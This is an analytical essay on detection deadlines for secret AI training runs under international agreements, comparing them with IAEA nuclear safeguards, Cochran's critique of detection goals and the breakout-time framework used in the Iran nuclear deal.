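# How Quickly a Secret AI Training Run Must Be Detected

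## What makes detection timely

A covert training run is the secret training of an AI model in breach of an agreement not to train it. Companies or states might make such an agreement because they fear what a more capable model could do, or because each would slow down if the others did too. The agreement protects them only if they detect a breach while they can still respond. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem, so they base their detection targets on the time a state would need to turn diverted material into a bomb. An AI agreement would need a similar target, and it helps to set one by working out the steps a violator must take and their order.

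### From chips to a working model

A large AI model begins as a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, set at random. The developer uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust the weights a little at a time until the function predicts text and other data well. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, describes this as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large corpus. Pachocki holds that most other techniques in the field only harness the intelligence this process produces.

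A run's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations it performs, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most powerful systems of that year were trained with roughly 10^25 FLOP. Analysts compare stocks of different chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. The same amount of training compute takes less time on more chips, so a violator can partly choose how long a run lasts.

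The first large run produces a raw model that predicts well but is awkward to use. Post-training makes it useful, partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training reinforces whatever scored well. Running the trained model to do work is called inference. Training and inference can use the same chips, so inspectors can't tell which one a data centre is doing just from seeing that it is busy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the core problems of verification the difficulty of telling what chips are doing when their owner wants to mislead.

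Chips are still the easiest part of the process to watch. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that data and algorithms are easy to copy, while large clusters of chips take up space and draw power. It adds that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

### The stages of a violation

A promise of restraint can cover training, internal use or release, and some proposals would also restrict data centres. A violator who wanted the full benefit of a forbidden model would go through six stages.

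| Stage | What the violator does | Promise it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Gather chips | Buys, diverts or hides chips and finds power for them | A limit on data centres or undeclared chips |
| Train | Carries out the first large run | A promise not to train |
| Post-train | Turns the raw model into a useful one | A promise not to train, if the text covers post-training |
| Evaluate | Tests what the model can do | Usually none, unless the text counts tests as use |
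| Use internally | Puts the model to work on the developer's own tasks | A promise not to use the model internally |
| Deploy widely | Offers it to customers, state agencies or the public | A promise not to release |

The stages in the table can overlap in practice. Developers test unfinished versions, and staff may start using a model before its post-training ends.

The time available for detection runs from the first forbidden act, which comes at a different stage under each agreement. If two companies agree only to hold back release, either may train a model and use it in-house for a year, and the violation begins on the day it releases the model. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them from that day on. Under a limit on data centres, the violation begins when the chips arrive, before any training, so the other parties gain the time the violator needs to install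 and test the hardware. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as the two violations that states would have to detect under an international agreement. Unauthorised training runs include those above an agreed compute threshold and those without a licence.

Who made the promise also matters. Courts and regulators can order a company in their country to shut down a data centre. No such authority exists between states, so the response may have to start with diplomacy.

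### Lag, response and window

Three quantities decide whether detection comes in time. The detection lag, D, is the time from the start of a violation to a finding that the other parties accept. The response time, L, runs from that finding until a response takes effect. The exploitation window, W, runs from the start of the violation until the violator holds an advantage that a response can no longer remove. Detection is timely when

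D + L < W.

Suppose W is six months and L is two months. If a violator starts a forbidden run on 1 January, a response must take effect before 1 July to work. The other parties need two months to agree on a response and carry it out, so they must have their finding before 1 May, and D must be shorter than four months. Even with strong evidence, a finding on 1 June would be too late, because the response would not take effect until 1 August.

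The word "accept" matters in the definition of D because a satellite photograph in February only raises a suspicion. If the accused government explains it away until May, the lag is four months, and the early photograph has not shortened it. Similarly, L continues past the announcement of a response until the response takes effect. A ban on selling chips to the violator, for instance, does not affect the chips already running.

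No one will know any of the three numbers exactly beforehand, and averages can mislead. A monitoring system that finds half of all violations within two months and never finds the rest has a short average detection time for the cases it catches, but in the example above it still fails half the time. The useful target is therefore the probability that D plus L is shorter than W. A high enough probability may also deter violations, because a violator who expects to lose the trained model before using it has little reason to start.

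### Three meanings of exploitation

The parties cannot set the length of W until they specify what they are trying to prevent. There are at least three candidates, and they imply very different lengths.

One possible deadline for detection is the end of the forbidden training run. This is the right deadline for parties who think the model's existence is itself the danger, because it might escape control or be stolen. The response must interrupt the run, because once the weights exist, the violator can copy them to another site, and shutting down the data centre no longer gets rid of them.

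If the concern is harmful use, the other parties must detect the run before the violator can use the model for a particular harmful act, such as a large cyberattack or the design of a weapon. Reaching that point will often take some post-training and testing after the main run, but it could come sooner if a half-trained version is good enough. The other parties may still be able to respond after the run ends, by repairing vulnerable software or trying to seize the weights.

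*Lasting lead.* Detection comes too late once the violator is so far ahead, militarily or economically, that the others cannot remove its advantage. This depends as much on the rivals as on the violator. If the rivals can resume their own training and catch up within a few months, detection may never come too late.

As an invented example, suppose the run takes three months, a harmful act becomes possible after five, and a lasting lead after twelve, with L at two months throughout. Then D must be under one month to prevent a completed run, under three to prevent harmful use, and under ten to prevent a lasting lead. Inspectors who need two and a half months to establish a violation would be far too slow to prevent a completed run but would have ample time to prevent a lasting lead. Two experts could therefore agree on every number and still disagree about whether verification is fast enough,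 because they want to prevent different outcomes.

Using a single L is also a simplification, because different goals require different responses. Halting a run in progress requires reaching particular machines within days or weeks, while preventing a lasting lead may only require the other parties to restart their own programmes.

The lasting-lead window is probably the hardest to estimate, because a model in internal use may help build its successor. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI across the industry has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. If he is right, a few months of secret internal use could add more to a developer's lead than the same few months would have in 2024, and W would be shorter.

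### What "early" has meant since 1946

Wasil and colleagues want verification of AI agreements to give "early and reliable warning signs". They count a warning as early if it comes before a nation has achieved any meaningful unauthorised advantage in advanced AI development, and reliable if non-compliance is very likely to be detected. Their definition of "early" is closest to the lasting-lead meaning, but it is stricter because a meaningful advantage need not last. It also ignores the time needed to respond, so a warning that came one day before the advantage would count as early even though it left too little time to act.

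They trace the idea, in a footnote, to the first American plan for controlling nuclear weapons, which does include the response. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) wrote the plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, for a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. It is usually named after Acheson and David Lilienthal, who chaired the board that wrote it. One of its six criteria for a workable system expresses D + L < W by requiring that danger signals be unambiguous and reliable, and that they "flash early enough" for other nations, alone or together, to take appropriate action.

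Barnard and colleagues doubted that inspection alone would work. They thought that a single plant for enriching uranium by diffusion would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, and that good scientists would not want the job. They proposed changing what counted as a violation. An international authority would own all uranium mining and all the dangerous plants. Anyone else who opened a mine would be in violation, whatever the ore was for, so other nations would not have to wait for proof of misuse. They argued that a forbidden operation is far easier to discover than the misuse of a permitted one.

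The plan's rule lengthens W by counting time from the first physical step, when most of the work still lies ahead. It also shortens D by reducing the time spent arguing over whether a violation has happened.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report also sorted activities by how long a cheat would need to make weapons. It was willing to leave one type of power reactor in national hands, under modest supervision, partly because the fuel was "denatured", or mixed with material that made it unsuitable for explosives. A government that diverted the fuel might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. For the dangerous plants, the report proposed spreading facilities and stockpiles among nations rather than relying on speed, because it expected no guard force to stop a determined government from seizing a plant on its own soil. Such a seizure would be a flagrant violation, but it would not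 produce a lasting lead because other nations would have similar facilities.

The mining rule carries over fairly well to a ban on large undeclared clusters of AI chips, because the existence of such a cluster is itself a breach. It carries over much less well to data centres that everybody knows about. Uranium had few commercial uses in 1946, so Barnard and colleagues could propose taking the whole supply out of national hands. AI chips have many ordinary commercial uses, so an inspector at a declared site has to work out whether somebody is using a lawful installation unlawfully, which is the question Barnard and colleagues wanted to avoid. There is also no obvious way to denature a chip, so nothing guarantees the other parties a delay of two or three years.

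### Why the question became practical in late 2026

Until 2026, this was mostly a matter for researchers. In a letter that July, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AIs above a specified level of capability. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites the letter and recommends that the government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

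On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Self-policing does not ensure that D ends, because D ends only when the other parties accept a finding, and a company's own audit may not persuade its rivals. Amodei's September essay had proposed outside evaluators with employee-like access to each company, partly to make promises checkable. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation with speed limits on AI that improves itself, but still rejected a full pause. He also welcomed White House steps towards a hotline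 with China for reporting AI incidents.

OpenAI's leaders then proposed limits of their own. On 22 November Pachocki called for common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. He did not say where the first limit should sit or when it should start, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman signed OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal would require safeguards before each step up, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

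Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. This makes the start of a violation harder to date, because a model's score falls gradually during training. A run could be lawful for weeks and become a breach near its end, with no change visible from outside the building. The parties might also disagree about the score. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models cut text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's do, so a naive comparison would show Anthropic much closer to any fixed limit. Unless the parties agree beforehand on how to measure perplexity, they would have to argue about it after the alarm, and the time this took would count towards D.

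## Nuclear safeguards: detection goals set by the time needed to make a bomb

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has inspected civilian nuclear plants since 1962. Its safeguards consist of these inspections and the accounting that goes with them. Countries that joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and they accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material so that others can check. Their agreements with the agency follow a model, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 28, safeguards aim at "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities" of nuclear material and at deterring diversion "by the risk of early detection". To divert material is to take it out of peaceful use, for weapons or for purposes unknown.

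The drafters did not define "timely" or "significant". The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts, worked on definitions for several years and proposed numbers in 1977. SAGSI offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such (Cochran 2005, *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*). The central numbers are still in use.

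### Quantities and conversion times

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (HEU), which is uranium with at least 20 per cent of that isotope. For low-enriched uranium, which fuels most power reactors, the figure is 75 kg of uranium-235. These amounts allow for unavoidable manufacturing losses.

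Conversion time is the agency's estimate of how long a state would need to turn a material into the metal components of a bomb. It depends on how much work remains. Metal only needs casting and machining, while an oxide must first be chemically converted to metal. Used reactor fuel needs reprocessing, in which workers extract the plutonium behind heavy shielding because the fuel is so radioactive. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment. The table lists these times beside the detection goals from the previous edition of the glossary (IAEA 2002).

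| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| Unirradiated compounds and mixtures of plutonium or HEU | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

The conversion times assume that the violator has already built the necessary workshops, tested the processes on dummy components made from substitute materials, and finished and tested the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They exclude the time for transporting the material and for final assembly. In 2001 the agency specified that it also assumes the state plans the whole sequence to finish at least one device with minimal risk of discovery. Conversion time is therefore close to an estimate of W, the exploitation window, for a competent violator who wants one bomb.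 Breakout time, the measure that later dominated negotiations with Iran, counts only the time needed to produce enough weapon-grade material.

### Why inspectors got a month

For metal, the detection goal is three to four times as long as the violator needs for conversion. The IAEA explained this difference in a booklet from the early 1980s. On SAGSI's advice, it had set detection times of "the same order of magnitude" as conversion times, which it took to mean one to three times as long. A conversion time of ten days therefore allowed a detection time of up to a month. The agency acknowledged that nobody could deduce such figures from physical or technical axioms, and that they also reflected policy.

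The policy partly reflected concern about disrupting the plants. The most reliable way to find out whether plutonium is missing is to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and measure everything. This often takes more than seven to ten days, so a plant that did it at that interval would never produce anything. The booklet put the practical limit at four such shutdowns a year and added that most operators would resist more than one or two. Between shutdowns, inspectors used cameras, seals and partial inventories, and at some larger plants they stayed permanently. With these methods, the agency was then aiming for detection within two to three weeks for plutonium and HEU, which is shorter than the month in the later glossary.

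A detection goal needs a probability as well as a deadline. SAGSI's guidelines called for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms below 5 per cent. At plants that process powders and liquids in bulk, the accounts never balance exactly, and inspectors call the gap "material unaccounted for". The missing material may be dust left in the pipes, or someone may have taken it to make a bomb. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) considers a reprocessing plant that takes in 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year and measures its input to within 1 per cent. The smallest loss that inspectors could reliably detect from its accounts would be 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities.

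Ordinary statistics can reproduce that figure. Suppose the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of just under 75 kg, about 1 per cent of the plutonium that passes through the plant in a year. To keep false alarms at 5 per cent, inspectors have to ignore any shortfall smaller than 1.645 standard deviations. To be detected 95 per cent of the time, a real loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations above that threshold, for a total of 3.29 standard deviations, or about 246 kg. On the same assumptions, a diversion of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing has been diverted. Cameras and seals improve the chance of detection, but in the early 1980s the agency had no satisfactory way to calculate by how much.

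### From a deadline to an estimate

The two editions of the glossary define detection time differently. In the 2001 edition, it is the maximum time that may elapse between a diversion and its detection, which puts a ceiling on the detection lag, D. In most countries, this maximum was supposed to roughly match the conversion time. In the 2022 edition, it is an estimate of the time available to detect a step in an "acquisition path", such as the time from the diversion to the end of the path, and so an estimate of what remains of W. An acquisition path is a series of steps by which a state could obtain one significant quantity of bomb-ready metal. For example, the state might divert declared spent fuel, reprocess it secretly at a declared plant and turn the plutonium into metal at a hidden site.

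The glossary's chapter on safeguards concepts listed the goals of one month, three months and one year in 2001 but no longer does. Whether they still apply depends on the country. The IAEA (2014) told its governing board that it would gradually draw up a separate plan for every state. For each plan, analysts work out the plausible acquisition paths and give each objective a priority, which determines how often and how thoroughly inspectors check. Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, add that the agency estimates how long the state would need to complete each step and the whole path.

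The agency is less strict with states for which it has drawn the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remains in peaceful use. To draw it, the agency must find no indication of secret nuclear activity anywhere in the country. Larrimore, a retired official who helped write the agency's inspection criteria, writes in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective* that the goals from the 1970s survived for 40 years with one modification. For spent fuel at reactors in these states, the agency lengthened the goal from three months to a year, on the assumption that it would probably notice secret preparations for reprocessing. In states without the broader conclusion, where the agency is less sure that nothing is hidden, the 2014 plan kept the older criteria, including their timeliness requirements, as the primary basis for work at declared sites.

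Kuperman and colleagues doubt that this trade is safe, because it requires great confidence that inspectors can find every secret plant in a country and that nobody will ship diverted material to a second country for processing. Outsiders also have less information than they once did. In 2000 the agency's annual safeguards report stated how far inspectors had met the quantity and timeliness goals, but the FDD (2017), a Washington think tank, found that later reports had progressively cut this kind of technical information.

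### Cochran's objection

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, accepted the agency's estimate for metal but criticized the detection goal based on it. He tested the estimate against Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. He estimated that the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had produced about 67 kg of HEU by 14 July, only 3 kg more than the bomb contained, so they probably did not have enough before that date. Shipping the metal to Los Alamos took about two days, and the last finished components left New Mexico by plane on the morning of 26 July, so Los Alamos must have made the last pieces in nine days or less.

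Little Boy was also fairly demanding to make, because it used more than one significant quantity and had several uranium components. A state with 25 kg of HEU would build an implosion bomb, which needs only one or two components. If wartime engineers managed the harder job in nine days, seven to ten days is a fair estimate for a modern state that has prepared. Cochran found it "puzzling" that the agency allowed itself a month.

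He thought the other rows of the table were too generous too. He argued that a state could convert plutonium compounds into a few bombs' worth of metal in a few days, so three weeks was too long. A country with its own reprocessing plant could divert plutonium that was already separated, so the months allowed for irradiated fuel would not apply. For countries without one, he cited an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study, which concluded that a crude plant could start up four to six months after construction began and deliver its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week later. He wanted every detection goal set at the lower end of the conversion time. He also considered the significant quantities for plutonium and HEU about eight times too large.

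Shorter detection goals would not have satisfied Cochran, though, because he thought both the month and the ten days were far too short for diplomacy. The bomb would be finished before the agency's staff could write their report and its board could refer the matter to the UN Security Council. If L alone is longer than W, then D + L < W cannot hold, and even instant detection would come too late. Cochran concluded that countries without nuclear weapons should not hold a significant quantity of separated plutonium or HEU at all, and should not have enrichment or reprocessing plants of pilot scale or larger. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 had avoided the same problem in a similar way, by barring individual countries from having the dangerous plants.

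Defenders of safeguards can reply that the system works mostly through deterrence. In its booklet, written some twenty years before Cochran's paper, the agency argued that the risk of detection only has to be high enough for a state that wants bombs to prefer another route, such as openly leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. A state caught after a month may have its bomb, but its lie would be exposed and it would face whatever other countries chose to do about it. This argument is good for a government that expects to live with the consequences, but weaker for one that believes it is about to be invaded. The agency also admitted that detection might carry no meaningful risk if the state did not expect effective sanctions, and that governments are very reluctant to specify sanctions in advance.

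Another answer is that a state that can convert metal in ten days has already built secret workshops and tested most of a bomb, and each of those steps was a chance to catch it. If inspectors or intelligence agencies notice the workshops, they have months or years of warning before the diversion. But their record at finding hidden facilities is mixed. Iraq's secret weapons programme came to light only after the country's defeat in 1991, and Iran's undeclared sites went unnoticed for years.

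Jennekens and Lovett (1989), in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, recorded a wide range of opinion on what "timely" should mean and how much timeliness inspectors needed. Jennekens was then running the agency's safeguards department. He and Lovett observed that many member states were putting more weight on assurance that nothing had gone missing and less on deterring diversion by early detection. A government that mainly wants reassurance about a neighbour it already trusts can wait for a yearly report.

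### Timely warning and military significance

American law sets a stricter test, at least on paper. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, a country needs US consent to reprocess fuel of American origin. Officials must first judge whether the risk of proliferation would rise significantly. They must give foremost consideration to whether the United States would have timely warning of any diversion, well in advance of when the country could turn the material into a bomb. The words "well in advance" allow for L, which the IAEA's goals do not.

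Three years later, after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the IAEA faced the same issue. According to *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997), people asked whether inspectors would have detected misuse of the reactor in time for corrective action. In Washington, the argument peaked over Japan's request for advance consent to decades of reprocessing. Critics read timely warning as a technical test. On that reading, no inspection system could pass, because separated plutonium can be made into a bomb in a few weeks. The Reagan administration answered that timely warning could be a foremost consideration without being the only one, and that a country's alliances, politics and openness also affect how much warning others will get. The agreement with Japan took effect in 1988.

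Both sides had a point. Political signs can appear long before any diversion, and in an open society allied to the United States they probably would. But a judgement about a country's intentions can become outdated while the country still has plutonium in storage, and the technical reading was meant to protect against that risk.

The superpowers' arms treaties used another standard. In 1988 the Senate was considering the treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, told senators that effective verification meant detecting any militarily significant Soviet violation in time for the United States to respond effectively and deny the Soviets the benefit. This is nearly the same condition as D + L < W, with W ending when the violation starts to benefit the violator. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added, for the treaty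 on long-range weapons, that verification should reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk.

Nitze's test allows small violations. Each side had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have altered the balance, and inspectors could concentrate on cheating large enough to matter. Similarly, according to a footnote in the IAEA's booklet, one significant quantity might have considerable local military importance in some countries without nuclear weapons, but hardly any political or military meaning in a country that already had them. How much cheating inspectors must be able to detect therefore depends on what the other parties have, which a table of materials cannot show. But somebody has to judge which violations are significant, and a government that wants to keep a treaty alive will be tempted to find each one too small to matter.

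### The same scheme for AI

Most of the parts of the nuclear scheme have an obvious counterpart in an agreement to limit AI training.

| Nuclear safeguards | AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Training compute above which a dangerous model cannot be ruled out |
| Starting material | What the violator already has: a finished model, a raw model, or only chips |
| Conversion time | Time from that starting point to a usable model |
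| Workshops built, processes tested, other parts ready | Chips installed, code tested on small runs, data collected |
| Material unaccounted for | Chip-hours that the owner cannot explain |

The IAEA uses different conversion times for different materials, because a state with plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal is much closer to a bomb than a state with reactor fuel. Likewise, a developer that has trained a forbidden model and promised not to use it only has to start running it. A developer with a raw model still has to do post-training, and one with only chips has to do the whole training run. An AI agreement would need a separate detection goal for each case, and the shortest would apply to finished models in storage.

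A head start can also reduce the work that remains. Cochran calculated that a state enriching natural uranium to weapon grade needs 5,422 units of enrichment work for one significant quantity, but only 894 if it starts from fresh reactor fuel and is willing to waste some of it. Similarly, a developer could train a lawful model using nine tenths of the permitted compute, then do the rest of the run, a little more than a tenth, in secret.

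The IAEA assumes that a violator has everything ready, and this assumption suits AI even better than it suits bombs. A country that machines dummy bomb components has no innocent explanation. But AI developers routinely collect data, test code on small runs and build evaluation tools, and they could keep doing so under an agreement that still allowed smaller models. These preparations would therefore give inspectors almost no warning. For the same reason, an AI agreement could not easily copy the IAEA's concession on spent fuel, which allows slower detection because the agency expects to notice a secret reprocessing plant.

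Copying the IAEA's goals along with its method would be a mistake. Suppose a prepared developer needs three months for a forbidden run and a fourth for post-training, and the parties want to stop the developer before it has a usable model. W is then four months. A goal of one to three times the conversion time would give inspectors four to twelve months, by which time the model would already be finished. If a response takes two months (L), D has to be under two months. The parties should estimate the conversion time as the IAEA does, but then subtract L rather than multiply by up to three.

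The bookkeeping problem also applies to AI chips. Suppose an owner declares a million H100e and can account for 99 per cent of their working time. The equivalent of 10,000 chips is then unaccounted for. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, a plausible rate for an H100 in training, those chips would perform 10^25 FLOP in 29 days if the owner could pool them, about as much as it took to train the most powerful models of 2024. As with the large reprocessing plant, a tiny percentage of a very big operation can be more than one significant quantity. How often inspectors should visit such sites, and whether they should come at random, is a separate problem.

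### Where the comparison breaks down

Nuclear accounting depends on plutonium being in one place at a time. If 8 kg is taken from a store, an inspector who arrives a month later can still discover the loss, and if inspectors recover the metal, the state no longer has it. A violator can copy model weights, so an inspector could find every declared file in place while a duplicate ran in another country, and recovering one copy would not show whether others existed. A second bomb takes another 8 kg of plutonium, but a second copy of a model needs no further training, only chips to run it on. The first violation therefore matters more than it does with bombs and is harder to undo.

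Chip-hours are more like nuclear material, because each can be used only once. But they leave no stock that inspectors could measure afterward. Once a secret run ends, the chips are still in their racks and look the same as before. Inspectors would need trustworthy records made during the run, while the IAEA can often do without such records.

The compute needed for a given capability also falls every year as developers find better methods, while the significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg since SAGSI's day. Suppose the compute needed drops to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP when the parties sign their agreement will take about 10^25 two years later, and a hidden cluster that would have needed 90 days for the run will need ten. W shrinks even if the violator buys no more chips, so a detection goal that left ample time at the signing may become useless. The parties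 could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but each cut would bring more ordinary companies under inspection and make smaller hidden clusters worth looking for. Skill also reduces the material needed for a bomb, and Cochran objected to the significant quantities partly because good designers need much less plutonium. But physics sets a minimum for plutonium, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI compute.

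Finally, AI has no agreed equivalent of a first bomb. Governments broadly accept that a country's first nuclear weapon is the event to prevent, and a device either explodes or it doesn't. AI models improve gradually, and a government worried about cyberattacks will draw the line at a different model from one that fears losing control of AI. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, since post-training may add a good deal of capability. OpenAI has suggested limits based on perplexity as a better unit, but the parties would still have to decide which score is dangerous.

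Nitze's standard works better here than the significant quantity does, because the parties can define a violation by the advantage they fear. A state with strong AI programmes could then tolerate a rival's small breach, as the superpowers could tolerate a few hidden missiles, while a state without such programmes could not. The parties would still need numbers to plan inspections. SAGSI's experience suggests that experts can supply usable numbers without deriving them from physics, provided everyone treats them as provisional. SAGSI's numbers could remain in use, still provisional, for more than forty years because the properties of plutonium do not change. The parties to an AI agreement would probably have to renegotiate their numbers every year or two, and each time they would argue again about what counts as a breach.

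## Iran: nuclear sites found years late

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty from the start, but it twice built a uranium enrichment plant without telling the inspectors. Both plants were built to house gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas to raise its share of uranium-235. Outsiders exposed both plants late, but before either could produce material for a bomb.

### Natanz and Fordow

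Iran began building the larger plant, near Natanz, in about 2001, after working on centrifuges in secret since the 1980s. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed the site, and President Khatami acknowledged it, according to USIP's *Timeline of Iran's Nuclear Activities*. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, visited in February 2003 and found the work further along than his agency had realised. The Arms Control Association reported that a pilot plant there already had more than 100 centrifuges and was due to start that June. Iran planned to put the first centrifuges into the much bigger commercial plant in early 2005.

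The commercial plant did not start until February 2007. By November 2008 it had produced 839 kg of low-enriched gas (IAEA, 2009). At a typical enrichment of 3.5 per cent, that gas contained about 20 kg of uranium-235, less than the 25 kg in one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Six years after the exposure, the plant's entire output would still not have been enough for a bomb, even if Iran had enriched it further.

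In those six years Iran negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, suspended enrichment, resumed it and came under UN sanctions. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped a separate weapons programme in late 2003, mainly because of the pressure that followed the exposure. The American invasion of neighbouring Iraq that spring may also have contributed.

The second plant, Fordow, lies under a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran said that work there began in 2007, but Heinrich (2009), in *IAEA sees risk Iran hiding more nuclear activity*, reported that the IAEA had evidence of a start in 2002. Western diplomats said Iran disclosed the plant only after learning that American, French and British intelligence services had found it. Iran told the IAEA on 21 September 2009, and the leaders of those three countries announced the discovery four days later, according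 to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Inspectors who visited that October found pipework but no centrifuges. The plant had room for about 3,000, and Iran planned to open it in 2011. Work continued after the IAEA rebuked Iran, and by early 2012 Fordow was enriching uranium to 20 per cent.

How late the discoveries were depends on what counted as a breach. Until February 2003, Iran had to report a new plant to the IAEA only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the unfinished halls at Natanz were not in themselves a violation. Iran then accepted a stricter rule that required it to report a plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 it announced a return to the old rule, which the IAEA did not accept. In his *Introductory Statement* to the IAEA Board, ElBaradei called the late notice of Fordow inconsistent with Iran's obligations. Under the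 stricter rule, the delay is counted from the decision to build, much as the American plan of 1946 would have counted it from mining.

### How analysts calculate breakout time

Breakout time became the usual measure of the danger. It is how long Iran would take to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on the number and quality of Iran's centrifuges, the size of its uranium stockpile, and how enriched that stockpile already is.

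Enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes about nine tenths of the effort of reaching 90 per cent, which is weapon grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020). Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. Enrichment to 20 per cent removes all but 28 of the others. At 60 per cent about five of the others remain, and at 90 per cent about one.

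Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If an operator turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, with uranium-235 shares f, p and w, then

work = P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x)).

One significant quantity, a bomb's worth, is 27.8 kg of uranium at 90 per cent enrichment. Making it from 60 per cent material, with the waste left at 20 per cent, takes 48.6 kg of feed and, by the formula, about 62 units of separative work. Cochran's figure for starting from natural uranium was 5,422 units. Iran's oldest centrifuge, the IR-1, does a little under one unit a year, so 5,000 of them would need more than a year to make this amount from natural uranium. From 60 per cent material, they would need about five days, plus the time to reconnect the machines.

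The same arithmetic shows why Fordow was alarming despite its small size. Its 3,000 centrifuges would have needed two years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb if they started with natural uranium, but only about four months if they started with reactor-grade uranium from Natanz.

Published estimates of breakout time still differ, because analysts have to guess how well the newer centrifuges work, how many will break and how quickly technicians can reconnect them. The Institute for Science and International Security calculated 1.0 to 1.6 months, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran can Make Uranium for Nuclear Bomb in Just One Month*, when the official American figure was two to three months. Breakout time also leaves out the remaining steps, such as making the metal core, building the explosive device and fitting it to a missile. American officials estimated in 2022 that those steps would take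 Iran about a year.

### A deal designed around one year

In 2015 Iran and six powers agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, usually called the Iran nuclear deal. The negotiators worked backwards from a breakout time of one year. A State Department official later told the Congressional Research Service that breakout had been a useful way to quantify American negotiating goals (*Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*, 2026).

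Before an interim deal in 2013, Iran was running over 10,000 IR-1 centrifuges and had about 200 kg of uranium gas enriched to 20 per cent. The 2015 deal allowed it to keep 6,104 centrifuges installed, enrich uranium with 5,060 of them, and hold up to 300 kg of gas enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent. Each centrifuge does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, so 5,060 do about 4,550. Starting from natural uranium, they would take a little over 14 months to make enough for one bomb. If Iran used its permitted stockpile first, they would take about a year.

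The extra months were meant to give governments time to respond. Inspectors visited the declared plants constantly, and the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* judges that they would almost certainly have noticed an attempt to break out there. If they had needed a month to establish a violation, the old breakout time would have left governments one or two months to agree on sanctions or prepare an attack, and the deal would have left eleven. Cochran had objected that diplomacy takes longer than making a bomb, and the deal addressed this by slowing the first step in making one.

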